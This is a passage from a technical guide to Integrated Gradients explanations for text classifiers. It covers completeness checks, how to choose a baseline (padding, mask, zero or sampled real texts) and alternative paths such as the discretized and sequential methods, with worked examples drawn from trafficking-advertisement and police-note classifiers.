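Extra steps take more time and memory. Aghababaei and colleagues needed about half a second on a graphics processor to run 300 steps on a short text. By default, Captum processes all the points at once, which can exhaust the memory on a long document. Setting a smaller batch size avoids this without changing the calculation.

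### Checking the sum

Completeness lets an analyst detect numerical error without knowing the exact attributions. The completeness gap is the sum of the computed attributions minus the total they should reach, $F(x) - F(x')$. The example above has only one feature, so the gap equals the error, which is −0.5 with 4 steps and −0.1 with 20. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the sum and use more steps if it is too far off. Captum reports the gap, as the "convergence delta", only if the user requests it.

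The size of the gap means little unless it is compared with the total that the attributions should add up to. For the invented advertisement about Mia, that total is 2.4, so a gap of 0.12 is 5% of it. If the text and the baseline had nearly the same score, the total would be near zero and the same gap could be larger than it, so a percentage would be useless.

Individual attributions can have errors larger than the gap, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* tutorial uses the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ as an example, with the input $(5, 2)$ and a baseline of zero. The exact attributions are $3\tfrac{1}{3}$ and $-1\tfrac{1}{3}$, which sum to 2. With 100 steps, the software returns 3.3428 and −1.3371, which sum to 2.0057, so the gap is 0.0057. The first attribution is too high by about 0.0095, and the second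 is too low by about 0.0038.

The errors can cancel completely. For $f(x_1) - f(x_2)$, where $f$ is the function with the corner at 1, an input of $(2, 2)$ and a baseline of $(0, 0)$ give exact attributions of +1 and −1. The right-endpoint rule with four steps gives +0.5 and −0.5. Each attribution is half its correct size, but the gap is zero because the errors have opposite signs. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the attributions token by token would expose the problem.

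An explanation with a gap of zero may still not be useful. Completeness holds for every baseline, so the gap can be zero even when the baseline is badly chosen. It can also be zero when the classifier has learned nothing worthwhile about trafficking. The gap would not have revealed the fault with RoBERTa's positions either, because the attributions and the scores agree when software computes both with the same wrong positions. A large gap is more informative. If it persists as the number of steps grows, the analyst should look for a programming error, such as code that explains one class and checks the sum against another.

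### From 768 numbers to one shade

Adding up a token's 768 attributions preserves completeness. The software then usually rescales the tokens' totals for display, which can remove information an investigator needs.

Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret* divides each token's attribution by the norm of all the attributions in the text, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. This keeps the proportions between tokens in the same text but loses the size of the total. A text with attributions of 3 and 4 has a norm of 5, so they become 0.6 and 0.8. A text with attributions of 0.03 and 0.04 gets the same two values, although its words barely moved the score.

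The attributions in PyPI's example for "I love you, I like you" appear to have been rescaled this way, since their squares add up to 1. Their sum, about 2.08, depends on the rescaling, so it can't serve as a completeness check. Analysts should therefore save the unscaled attributions before producing a picture.

A more serious mistake is to divide each token's sum by the norm of that token's own list. Suppose the embeddings have only two numbers. One token has attributions of (0.6, 0.3), and another has (0.006, 0.003). Their sums are 0.9 and 0.009, so the first contributed 100 times as much. But their norms differ by the same factor:

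$$\frac{0.6 + 0.3}{\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.3^2}} = \frac{0.006 + 0.003}{\sqrt{0.006^2 + 0.003^2}} \approx 1.34$$

Both tokens get the same score and the same shade. The score now reflects only how closely the numbers in a token's list agree in sign and size, not how much the token contributed. A trivial word can even outrank an important one, so comparing the tokens becomes meaningless. The mistake is easy to make in code because taking the norm along the wrong dimension of a table can cause it.

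To make the attributions easier to read, Aghababaei and colleagues also set to zero any whose sign conflicted with the overall score, combined words that belong together grammatically, and hid everything below the average. Combining words helped with phrases such as "not lazy", where "not" had received most of the attribution. Hiding the opposing words would be risky for an investigator, because in an advertisement flagged as high-risk, those words lowered the score.

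### When gradients are unavailable

Integrated Gradients can't run on a commercial system that returns only answers, but the analyst can still delete or replace words and score the text again. LIME and SHAP can both work this way; LIME fits a simple model to the scores of many altered texts. Both methods measure somewhat different things from Integrated Gradients, so their results shouldn't be reported under that name.

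Integrated Gradients can be difficult to run even when the analyst has the whole model. Zainab and colleagues' document classifier runs the same BERT encoder twice, once on the first part of a document and once on the last. They rejected gradient-based attribution because standard tools would confuse the two runs. Captum's source code suggests how this can happen. To move along the path, Captum replaces the chosen layer's output with intermediate values every time the layer runs. Both parts of the document could therefore receive the same values, and the classifier's score would not correspond to the real document.

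A programmer could avoid this by writing a function that takes the embeddings of the two parts as separate inputs. Zainab and colleagues instead used a keyword search alongside LIME and SHAP, which needed hundreds of runs per document, so they demonstrated LIME and SHAP on only 10 documents. A custom function would also not have covered the whole system, because a small language model reviewed disagreements between two parts of the system for 289 of the 16,000 cables, and its written verdicts have no gradient leading back to the text.

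### Generative models as classifiers

A generative language model, which writes text one token at a time, can also act as a classifier. Suppose an analyst gives it an advertisement and asks whether the risk of trafficking is high, telling it to answer "yes" or "no". The model calculates a logit for every possible next token. The analyst can use the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" as the score and attribute it to the prompt's embeddings. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* demonstrates Integrated Gradients and word-deletion methods on Llama 2, whose weights can be downloaded.

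The prompt contains the analyst's question and the advertisement. If the baseline replaces both, the score is divided among the words of both. If the baseline keeps the question unchanged, the question's words get zero attribution, and the remaining attributions show what the advertisement contributed given that question. Rewording the question changes the score being explained, so the analyst should record the full prompt.

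When the answer has several tokens, the analyst can add up their log probabilities, each calculated with the earlier tokens in place. Because Integrated Gradients is linear, the attributions can be added in the same way. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering is harder to explain. The reasoning becomes part of the input for the final "yes", so much of the attribution may go to the model's own sentences. Keeping those sentences fixed leaves out the advertisement's influence on their content. The gradient can't recover this influence, because the model generates its reasoning by selecting discrete tokens, and gradients can't pass through that selection.

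## Choosing the baseline

Attributions add up to the text's score minus the baseline's, so they explain the difference between the two scores. For the police note labelled "ex-partner", if the baseline is a blank text, "partner" may get much of the credit, because without that word the classifier can't detect that the note concerns a relationship. If the baseline is a similar note about a current partner, both texts contain "partner" and the credit goes to "former". Neither result is wrong, but an officer needs to know which baseline the analyst used.

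*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) compares an attribution without a stated baseline to a speed without a reference point. "The car is doing 50" makes sense only because everyone assumes the speed is relative to the road. The paper proposes an all-black picture as the equivalent reference for images, but text has no such obvious default.

### What counts as neutral

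Sundararajan and colleagues based their choice of baseline on how people assign blame, by imagining the outcome without the supposed cause. They gave two criteria for a baseline that represents this absence. Its score should be near zero, so that the attributions divide up the score of the actual input, and it should convey a complete absence of signal. The second criterion is needed because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its "elephant" score is zero. With that photograph as the baseline, the attributions could reflect the microscope as well as the image being explained.

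*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) recommended an embedding of all zeros as the baseline for text. It argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small values, so an embedding of all zeros represents extreme unimportance. It acknowledged that no actual text has this embedding, whereas a black image is a valid image. The paper's text models were not transformers, and the argument is weaker for BERT because BERT rescales every token's embedding to a similar size before the first attention layer. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) speculated that a zero baseline was unsuitable for word embeddings and called the choice of baseline an open issue.

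Whether the near-zero criterion works also depends on the number of classes and the kind of score. An image classifier with 1,000 classes would be expected to give "elephant" a near-zero probability when the input contains no information, but in a two-class classifier, a near-zero probability of "high risk" means that the model is almost certain the advertisement is low-risk. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) instead describes the baseline as an input that leaves the model uncertain, which with two classes means a probability near 50%. Using logits instead of probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a single logit of zero has no fixed meaning. The difference between two logits does have one, since it is zero when the two classes are equally probable.

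Even 50% may be the wrong starting point. If 5.5% of advertisements involve trafficking, a well-calibrated classifier with no information about an advertisement would give it a probability of 5.5%, or a logit difference of about −2.8. If the advertisement scores 50%, its words raised the logit difference by about 2.8 from that baseline, but a 50% baseline would show no overall change to explain.

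### Equal scores, different answers

Two baselines can have the same score and still give different attributions. Take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where it equals 1. On a straight path the slope for $x_1$ is the current value of $x_2$, which averages $(x'_2 + 1)/2$. Each attribution is therefore:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - x'_1)\,\frac{x'_2 + 1}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (1 - x'_2)\,\frac{x'_1 + 1}{2}$$

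| Baseline | Score at baseline | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three baselines score exactly zero, and their attributions all satisfy completeness. If $f$ were the logit difference in a two-class classifier, the predicted probability would also be 50% at each baseline. Investigators therefore can't use any of these checks to choose between the three.

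More than three answers are possible. A baseline of $(a, 0)$ scores zero for every $a$ and gives $x_1$ an attribution of $(1 - a)/2$, so someone free to choose $a$ could produce any division of the score. With $a = -3$, for example, the attributions are 2 and −1, and $x_2$ appears to count against the result.

An analyst has to justify a baseline by what it represents and how the model responds to it. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ recorded whether two words were present, $(0, 0)$ would be the natural baseline because it would mean that both words are missing. But the numbers in an embedding can be negative, and zero has no special meaning among them.

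### Blank vectors and special tokens

The simplest baseline is the zero vector, which represents a word's absence by replacing its embedding with zeros. The model was not trained on such inputs. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) argues that the unfamiliar inputs between a zero baseline and the text distorted attributions in a large language model.

Shrinking a token's whole embedding toward zero before BERT's rescaling step also causes a numerical error. The rescaling undoes the shrinkage, so a half-size embedding has the same effect as the original. The score stays almost constant until the embedding is practically zero, then changes abruptly. Because this change falls between two ordinary steps of the calculation, the attributions come out far too small and the completeness gap is large.

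Padding tokens fill the unused space after a short text, so a baseline made of them represents the absence of any written text. Software normally also supplies an attention mask, which lists the positions the model should ignore. If the mask hides the padded positions throughout the calculation, the model also ignores the real words as they appear there, and every word gets zero attribution. If the analyst keeps the original text's mask, as Seldon does, the model processes the padding as if it were words, which it never did in training.

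The mask token is arguably a better stand-in for a missing word, because BERT was trained partly to guess words that this token had replaced. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that the mask token's embedding should ideally be about equally close to every word, while the padding embedding is untrained and might happen to be close to a particular word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask token, but they suspect that training changed the padding embedding.

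However, BERT's training hid only a minority of the words in any text, so a text made entirely of mask tokens is unfamiliar to the model. Developers also usually leave the mask token out when they fine-tune the classifier. The argument for a mask baseline is stronger for diffusion language models, which learn to fill in text with many masked tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this baseline for such a model and notes that models that generate one token at a time have no equivalent token. For those models, Enguehard suggests padding, while Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or zeros.

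The unknown token stands for text that the tokenizer can't represent, so using it as the baseline represents absence as text the model can't identify. This is risky for escort advertisements because BERT's vocabulary lacks many emojis. The tokenizer replaces them with the unknown token, which a classifier could learn to associate with high risk. Seldon's code causes a related problem by treating the unknown token as a marker and keeping it in the baseline. An emoji that becomes an unknown token then gets zero attribution, however much it affected the score.

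Another option is the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. This doesn't correspond to a real token either, and a simple average gives an obscure word fragment as much weight as "the".

Any of these baselines may already favour a class. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) tested for this in a transformer that judges whether a document is relevant to a search query, averaging the score for "relevant" minus the score for "not relevant" over 1,000 examples. The average difference was 1 for the original texts, 0.67 with every token replaced by zeros, and 0.21 with padding instead of zeros. It stayed at 1 when only the query was replaced, so attributions against that baseline would have summed to almost zero.

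Length matters too. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured the model's output for texts made only of mask or padding tokens, where values near zero are better:

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.12 |

The mask baseline was close to neutral at 25 tokens or more but not in very short texts. An analyst who tests a baseline on long documents therefore shouldn't assume it suits a ten-word message.

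### Real texts as baselines

A real text used as the baseline is at least a valid input, and it makes the comparison easy to state. Suppose the note says "her former partner came back" and the baseline says "her current partner came back". If each word is one token, only one token differs, so by completeness, "former" receives the entire difference in score. The analyst could get the same number without gradients by scoring both texts and subtracting. Integrated Gradients becomes useful when several words differ.

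The words have to line up, because the method compares the texts position by position. If the baseline were "her partner came back", the method would compare "former" with "partner" and "partner" with "came". If an ordinary advertisement used as the baseline also has "cash" in the same position, "cash" gets zero attribution even if the classifier relied on it heavily. The analyst also has to decide what a neutral advertisement looks like, which can build their assumptions into the result.

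Sampling many real texts reduces the dependence on any one of them. The method known as Expected Gradients calculates attributions against each sampled text and averages them:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x')\big], \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[F(x')\big]$$

Absence now means having whatever such texts usually contain, and the attributions explain why this text's score differs from the sample's average. That average depends on which texts are sampled. If half of the sampled advertisements are high-risk because the developers balanced their training data, the average will be much higher than for advertisements in general. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) cites particle physicists who got more meaningful attributions by averaging over ordinary background events than by using a baseline of zeros. The equivalent for trafficking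 would be a sample of advertisements with no known link to it.

Averaging attributions is different from averaging the baselines first. In the product example, the baselines $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$ give attributions of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (½, ½) and add up to 1. Averaging the baselines gives $(-½, -½)$, which has a score of ¼. The attributions from that point are ⅜ each and add up to only ¾. The example also shows a weakness of Expected Gradients, because the average of ½ each hides the fact that the two baselines give completely different results. An analyst should save the separate results and report how much they vary.

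Texts of different lengths must be made the same length, which can change their scores. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) used Expected Gradients to explain how uncertain two language models were about their chosen answers to multiple-choice medical questions. They used other questions from the training data as references, cut or padded these to the length of the question being explained, and kept that question's attention mask.

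Achara and colleagues' classifier takes its answer from the last position that the attention mask leaves visible. In a padded reference, that position holds a padding token, so the reference's score can differ from the one the model gives when it processes the same reference normally. Completeness doesn't reveal the change, because the attributions still add up to the difference between the input's score and the reference's altered score. They recommend checking how much the preparation changed the reference's score.

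Investigators must also choose how many samples to use. Each sample in their method combines one random reference with one random point on the path. They used 512 samples from 256 references for the smaller model. For the larger one, they averaged three runs, each with 1,024 references and 1,024 samples.

### Searching for maximum uncertainty

Instead of deciding in advance what absence looks like, an analyst can search for an input that leaves the model as uncertain as possible. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, points out that an input can be uninformative to people, relative to the data, or to the model. A black image looks empty to a person, but it could be highly informative to a classifier that distinguishes black images from white ones. Tan therefore adjusts the input to maximise the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

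$$x' = \arg\max_x \Big(-\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x)\Big)$$

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely. The search runs once per model, and every input then uses the same baseline.

Tan tested the idea on artificial tables in which the relevant features were known. The baseline with the highest entropy was nearly the same as the one that gave the most accurate attributions. The match was looser for handwritten digits, where the relevant features were not known and Tan instead compared the attributions with the combined output of several explanation methods.

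Martino and Tschiatschek also aim for equal probabilities, but they start from the actual input and gradually alter it until the prediction approaches that target. They note that the target could instead be a tie between two chosen classes. This would suit an officer who wants to know why a note was labelled "ex-partner" rather than "current partner".

They tested their method only on image classifiers, and Tan's experiments didn't include text either. In a text classifier, the search would usually end at embeddings that correspond to no words, so the analyst couldn't show the baseline to anyone. The model's uncertainty also doesn't guarantee that the baseline is empty. A search that starts from the text might stop after a small change that changes the prediction but keeps most of the content, as with the altered photograph of the microscope. Many different inputs can also produce equal probabilities,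 as in the product example.

### Experiments on text models

Experiments on text classifiers have produced conflicting results about which baseline is best. Aghababaei and colleagues compared four on their RoBERTa model, using about 4,700 tweets and sentences from four datasets. They kept the markers unchanged and filled the other positions with zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens or the average embedding. When they removed the highest-ranked words and measured the change in the score, all four baselines performed similarly, though the mask token was consistently the worst by a small but statistically significant margin.

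The baselines differed more in their own scores. Zeros gave the lowest score at most text lengths, while padding and the average embedding gave high scores on longer texts. The mask token had the smallest numerical error, followed closely by zeros. Aghababaei and colleagues chose zeros because they did well on all three measures.

Enguehard's results favour the mask token strongly. The experiment covered three models and three collections of film reviews, and measured how far the prediction fell after the removal of the top 20% of words. A larger fall is better:

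| Model | Baseline | SST2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Padding | 0.251 | 0.186 | 0.208 |
| DistilBERT | Mask | 0.445 | 0.534 | 0.341 |
| RoBERTa | Padding | 0.227 | 0.169 | 0.151 |
| RoBERTa | Mask | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.354 |
| BERT | Padding | 0.235 | 0.117 | 0.201 |
| BERT | Mask | 0.345 | 0.302 | 0.307 |

The mask token performed better in all nine comparisons, often by a wide margin. RoBERTa gave opposite results in the two experiments, so the type of model can't be the whole explanation. The two teams trained their models for different tasks and used different removal tests, and such tests have their own biases.

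Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided removal tests by planting the right answer. They added artificial tokens to part of the training data so that one token always meant one label and another always meant the other. BERT then classified new texts containing these tokens almost perfectly, while a model trained without them did no better than chance. The planted token therefore had to be what determined the answer. The researchers counted how often Integrated Gradients ranked it first when they explained the logit:

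| Baseline | SST2 reviews | IMDB reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 29% | 59% | 41% |
| Mask | 71% | 99% | 69% |
| Padding | 79% | 28% | 36% |

Padding was the best baseline on the short SST2 reviews and the worst on the other two datasets. In a harder version of the test, the label depended on the order of two planted tokens. With padding as the baseline, the planted tokens made up only 14% to 27% of the two top-ranked tokens, compared with 47% to 71% with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each model, so the exact figures might change with another training run.

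On this evidence, the mask token is a reasonable first choice for a BERT classifier, but it is not a safe default. An analyst who can retrain the classifier could train a copy to rely on a planted token, then check which baselines give that token a high attribution. This would test the baselines on the kind of text the classifier handles, although a planted token is simpler than most of what a classifier learns.

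### A procedure for using several baselines

The analyst should first write down the comparison in one sentence, such as "Why did this advertisement score higher than ordinary escort advertisements in the same city?" The baseline for this question is a sample of those ordinary advertisements. A broader question, such as "Which words did the classifier rely on?", doesn't determine a single baseline, so the analyst should run several defensible ones. It is best to choose them before seeing any shading, because an analyst who has seen the results may be tempted to keep the baseline that produces the most convincing picture.

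The next step is to score each candidate at the same length and with the same attention mask as the actual text. Suppose the classifier gives the advertisement about Mia a logit of 2.1, where zero means a 50% probability of high risk. A text made of padding scores 1.8, or about 86%. The classifier already favours high risk before it sees any words, and only 0.3 remains to be explained. The analyst records this and drops the padding baseline. The other candidates give these invented results:

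| Baseline | Its score | "cash" | "sunday" | "town" | "mia" | Other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.8 | 2.4 |
| Unknown tokens | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average over ordinary advertisements | −1.9 | +1.3 | +1.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 | 4.0 |

The analyst should check the completeness gap for each row, so that numerical error isn't mistaken for a disagreement between baselines. They can then look for results that all the baselines share. In every row, "cash" has the largest attribution of the four named words and "sunday" has a positive one. "Town" and "mia" change sign, so the analyst shouldn't say that either word raised or lowered the score without naming the baseline. The sizes also vary, so a fair report would give the attribution of "cash" as a range from 0.7 to 1.3.

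A changed sign isn't necessarily an error. "Mia" might lower the score compared with a masked word but raise it compared with the words that ordinary advertisements have in that position. If the analyst set out to compare the advertisement with ordinary ones, the last row gives the relevant result, and the other rows show how much that result depends on the choice of baseline.

Even when different baselines give similar attributions, those attributions could share the same distortion if all the baselines are unfamiliar to the model. In the product example, the three baselines give the same total but divide it differently among the words. An analyst who gets a result like that should report that the attributions don't show which word mattered, then delete the words one at a time and together and report the scores.

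## Choosing the path between the baseline and the text

After choosing a baseline, the analyst still needs a path from it to the text. As the comparison with Shapley values showed, different paths can divide the same total differently. Take the function $x_1x_2$, which rises from 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ to 1 at the input $(1,1)$. Suppose $x_1$ grows steadily as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, while $x_2$ lags behind as $t^k$. Adding up the slopes along this path gives:

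$$\text{attribution of } x_1 = \int_0^1 t^k\,dt = \frac{1}{k+1}, \qquad \text{attribution of } x_2 = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

With $k = 1$ the path is straight and each feature's attribution is ½. With $k = 3$ the attributions are ¼ and ¾, and with $k = 9$ they are 0.1 and 0.9.

Integrated Gradients always uses a straight line between the baseline and the text. Researchers have proposed other paths for text, mainly because the straight line passes through inputs that don't correspond to real words.

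### Between the words

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with padding at (0, 0) and "cash" at (4, 2). Halfway along the straight line between them, the input is (2, 1), which is probably not the embedding of any word. Every other word in the advertisement is also halfway between padding and its own embedding, so the classifier receives a sentence made entirely of blends. Training adjusted the network's outputs for real tokens but did not control its slopes at the blends.

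*Jacobian Scopes* gives an example of the damage in Llama 3.2, using the model's logit for the word "liberal" after a sentence that mentioned Columbia. The gradient at the actual text pointed to "Columbia", but Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave most of the influence to the earliest tokens. About 1% of the way along the path, the gradients were very large and fell almost entirely on those tokens, because attention layers tend to put weight on early positions whatever they contain. Further along, the largest gradients often belonged to function words such as "and".

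The same researchers also ran a larger test on six generative models and two tasks. They blanked out the top-ranked tokens and measured how far the probability of the correct next word fell. They compared Integrated Gradients with a method that takes much less compute, which multiplies each embedding by the gradient at the actual text and uses no path. The simpler method did clearly better in six of the twelve comparisons and about equally well in five. Integrated Gradients did better only for Gemma-3 4B on translation.

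A point between words can still be meaningful to a model. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) tested language models on blends of two words' embeddings. The models treated a blend of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, and their answers about whether it meows depended on how close the blend was to each word. These blends lay between two real words, whereas Integrated Gradients usually blends every word with a blank.

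*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that a mask baseline solves the problem for its diffusion model, because the path then runs through states the model trained on. But that training replaced whole tokens with masks, so it covered both ends of the path but not the blends of token and mask in between.

### Bending the path toward real words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, proposed a path whose points lie near real words. For each word in the text, their algorithm works backward from the word to the baseline:

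1. It lists the word's nearest neighbours among the embeddings in the vocabulary.
2. It picks one neighbour as an anchor. A "greedy" rule picks the neighbour that needs the least adjustment in step 3, and an alternative rule picks the one with the most numbers already in range.
3. It adjusts the anchor so that each of its numbers lies between the word's value and the baseline's. A number outside that range is replaced by the word's value, moved $1/m$ of the way toward the baseline, where $m$ is the number of points.
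4. The adjusted anchor becomes a point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor.

Suppose $m$ is 4 and the neighbour of "cash" at (4, 2) is a word at (3, 5). The 3 lies between 0 and 4, so it stays. The 5 lies outside the range 0 to 2, so the method replaces it with 2 − 2/4 = 1.5, and the point becomes (3, 1.5). The method then multiplies the slope at each point by the step to the next one and adds up the results.

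Sanyal and Ren tested this on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa with three film review datasets (SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes). They report that it beat Integrated Gradients and three other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB, where Integrated Gradients did better. For DistilBERT on IMDB, removing the 20% of words it ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.319, compared with 0.182 for Integrated Gradients.

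It is less clear whether nearness to real words caused the gains. For DistilBERT on SST2, the new path reduced the average distance to the nearest word only from 0.344 to 0.227. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between this distance and the test score ranged from 1.00 to −0.68, and each correlation was based on just three methods. When Sanyal and Ren picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, they kept about 90% of the improvement over Integrated Gradients on IMDB, so searching for neighbours added little there.

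The discretized method keeps completeness in theory, but completeness is harder to achieve in practice. A continuous path has to cross the space between words, and the sum has to account for the slopes there, but taking slopes only near words leaves the points far apart. For Integrated Gradients, going from 10 points to 300 cut the average completeness gap from 8.1% to 0.7%. For the discretized method, the same change raised it from 2.3% to 11%, because extra points make the path longer. Sanyal and Ren reduced the gap by inserting midpoints between the anchors, which brings back points that are not words.

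Sinha Roy and Kundu found median gaps of 30% to 110% for the discretized method in their own tests. Their variant starts from evenly spaced points on the straight line and looks for an anchor near each one. Its gaps were 15% to 31%, still far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues aimed for.

The adjustment in step 3 may also be unnecessary. Sanyal and Ren wanted every number to only rise or only fall along the path, but Enguehard points out that the sum also works when numbers change direction. An analyst could then use the anchors' exact embeddings, but would lose the guarantee against misleading negative attributions that monotone paths provide.

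A path made entirely of real words could still pass through sentences that mean nothing. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) makes a similar point about genetic data, where each value along a discretized path can be valid even though the combination has never occurred.

### Changing one word at a time

Enguehard's Sequential Integrated Gradients varies one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. To explain "cash", it uses the advertisement with only "cash" masked as the baseline, and moves that one embedding along a straight line from the mask to the word. It then repeats this for every other word.

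Completeness now holds for each word separately. If $x^{(i)}$ is the text with word $i$ masked, the word's attribution before rescaling is:

$$\mathrm{SIG}_i(x) = F(x) - F\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

The analyst can get this number without gradients, as with any baseline that differs from the text in one word. Enguehard needed about five days on one graphics processor to explain 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT. Masking each word once would have required only one extra score per word.

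The attributions no longer add up to the difference between the text's score and a fully masked text's. Two small classifiers show the consequences, with 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is masked:

| Classifier | Integrated Gradients | Sequential method |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both words: $x_1x_2$ | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |
| Needs either word: $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 |

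The sequential method distinguishes the two classifiers, which Integrated Gradients can't do here. But an investigator who saw two zeros might conclude that neither word mattered, even though removing both would eliminate the score. Advertisements that repeat the same signal in several phrases could easily produce such zeros.

Enguehard writes that the method also loses symmetry. It does for individual numbers in different words' embeddings, but two identical words with interchangeable roles still get equal totals, because masking either one has the same effect.

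### How much of the gain comes from the path

Sanyal and Ren used padding as the baseline. Enguehard repeated their comparison with both padding and mask tokens. The table adds the other two methods to the earlier DistilBERT results for removing the top 20% of words, where a larger fall is better:

| Method | SST2, padding | SST2, mask | IMDB, padding | IMDB, mask | Rotten Tomatoes, padding | Rotten Tomatoes, mask |
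|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.186 | 0.534 | 0.208 | 0.341 |
| Discretized | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.297 | 0.304 | 0.257 | 0.273 |
| Sequential | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.585 | 0.564 | 0.378 | 0.331 |

The discretized method beat Integrated Gradients in all nine combinations of model and dataset when the baseline was padding, but lost in all nine when it was the mask token. The advantage of the bent path therefore depended on using a baseline that worked poorly with the straight path.

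Sinha Roy and Kundu's results have a related problem, because they changed the baseline to the mask token at the same time as the path. For DistilBERT on SST2, their method scored 0.389, against 0.248 for Integrated Gradients with a padding baseline. But Enguehard got 0.445 from Integrated Gradients just by switching the baseline to the mask token. Integrated Gradients with the mask token outscored Sinha Roy and Kundu's method in all six combinations of model and dataset that the two papers share. The comparison is rough because the samples differed, but it gives no sign that the new path helped.

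The sequential method did better, beating Integrated Gradients in seven of the nine combinations even with the mask token. Enguehard attributes this to the method preserving the meaning of the sentence. A simpler explanation is that it ranks words by the effect of masking them, which is close to what the test measures. Investigators can't use a removal test to decide between these explanations.

Aghababaei and colleagues did not find the same advantage on their RoBERTa model with a zero baseline. The sequential method improved on Integrated Gradients only for texts of up to about 10 tokens, and only on one of two measures. It took 4.7 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 for Integrated Gradients, so they kept the standard method.

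### Variants that change more than the path

Some recent methods alter other parts of the calculation. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, proposed Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, which works inside the transformer:

1. It runs Integrated Gradients separately on the token vectors at each layer, with 50 steps, and adds up the numbers for each token.
2. It calculates how the class score responds to each attention weight, meaning how strongly one token draws on another.
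3. It rescales the token scores and multiplies them by these attention gradients. It then averages over the layer's attention heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights.
4. It multiplies the resulting tables together, layer by layer, to trace influence through the network.

Each layer still uses a straight line from a blank reference, so the method doesn't avoid unfamiliar inputs. The rescaling and multiplication break completeness, and Mersha and Kalita claim only "approximate conservation". The method also loses implementation invariance, since two networks with identical outputs can have different attention weights. For the 12 layers of BERT-base, it needs about 600 gradient calculations, compared with 50 for Integrated Gradients.

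They applied it to film reviews, newsgroup posts and Amharic hate speech, using BERT and two multilingual models. On film reviews, they tested plausibility by comparing each method's top-ranked words with the words that people had marked as reasons. Their method's words overlapped more with the marked words than those of Integrated Gradients and four other methods did. They tested faithfulness by adding and removing parts of the input only for images, where their method did better than Integrated Gradients.

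Plausibility and faithfulness can move in opposite directions. Ballestero Ribó (2025), in *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, tested a variant that scores phrases as well as words, so that "not bad" can get a score of its own. It keeps the straight line but measures the slope in the direction of a whole group of words. On a BERT hate-speech classifier, its word scores agreed best with human annotations but did worst when the test removed words:

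| Method | Agreement with annotators | Fall in confidence after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Directional Gradients | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| SHAP | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Higher is better in both columns. An officer who chose the method with the most sensible-looking highlights would probably have chosen the least faithful one by this measure.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight line but averages the attributions over many baselines along it. This is equivalent to giving less weight to slopes near the original baseline, which could help if those slopes are distorted. However, the method loses completeness, because the attributions add up to the text's score minus the average score over the sampled baselines. For $x_1x_2$ with evenly spread baselines, each feature gets ⅓ and the total is ⅔ instead of 1.

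### When to leave the standard method

An analyst can check whether the straight line causes problems by scoring the inputs along it. If the advertisement about Mia gains 2.0 of its 2.4 points in the first tenth of the path, most of the attribution comes from inputs that are at least 90% blank. The analyst should also save each token's contribution at every step, because large contributions with opposite signs can cancel out in the score.

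If the check finds a problem, a better baseline is the first thing to try. In Enguehard's experiments, changing the baseline often made more difference than changing the path, and it takes no extra compute. Investigators who want to know what one word or phrase added to a particular sentence can test that directly by masking it.

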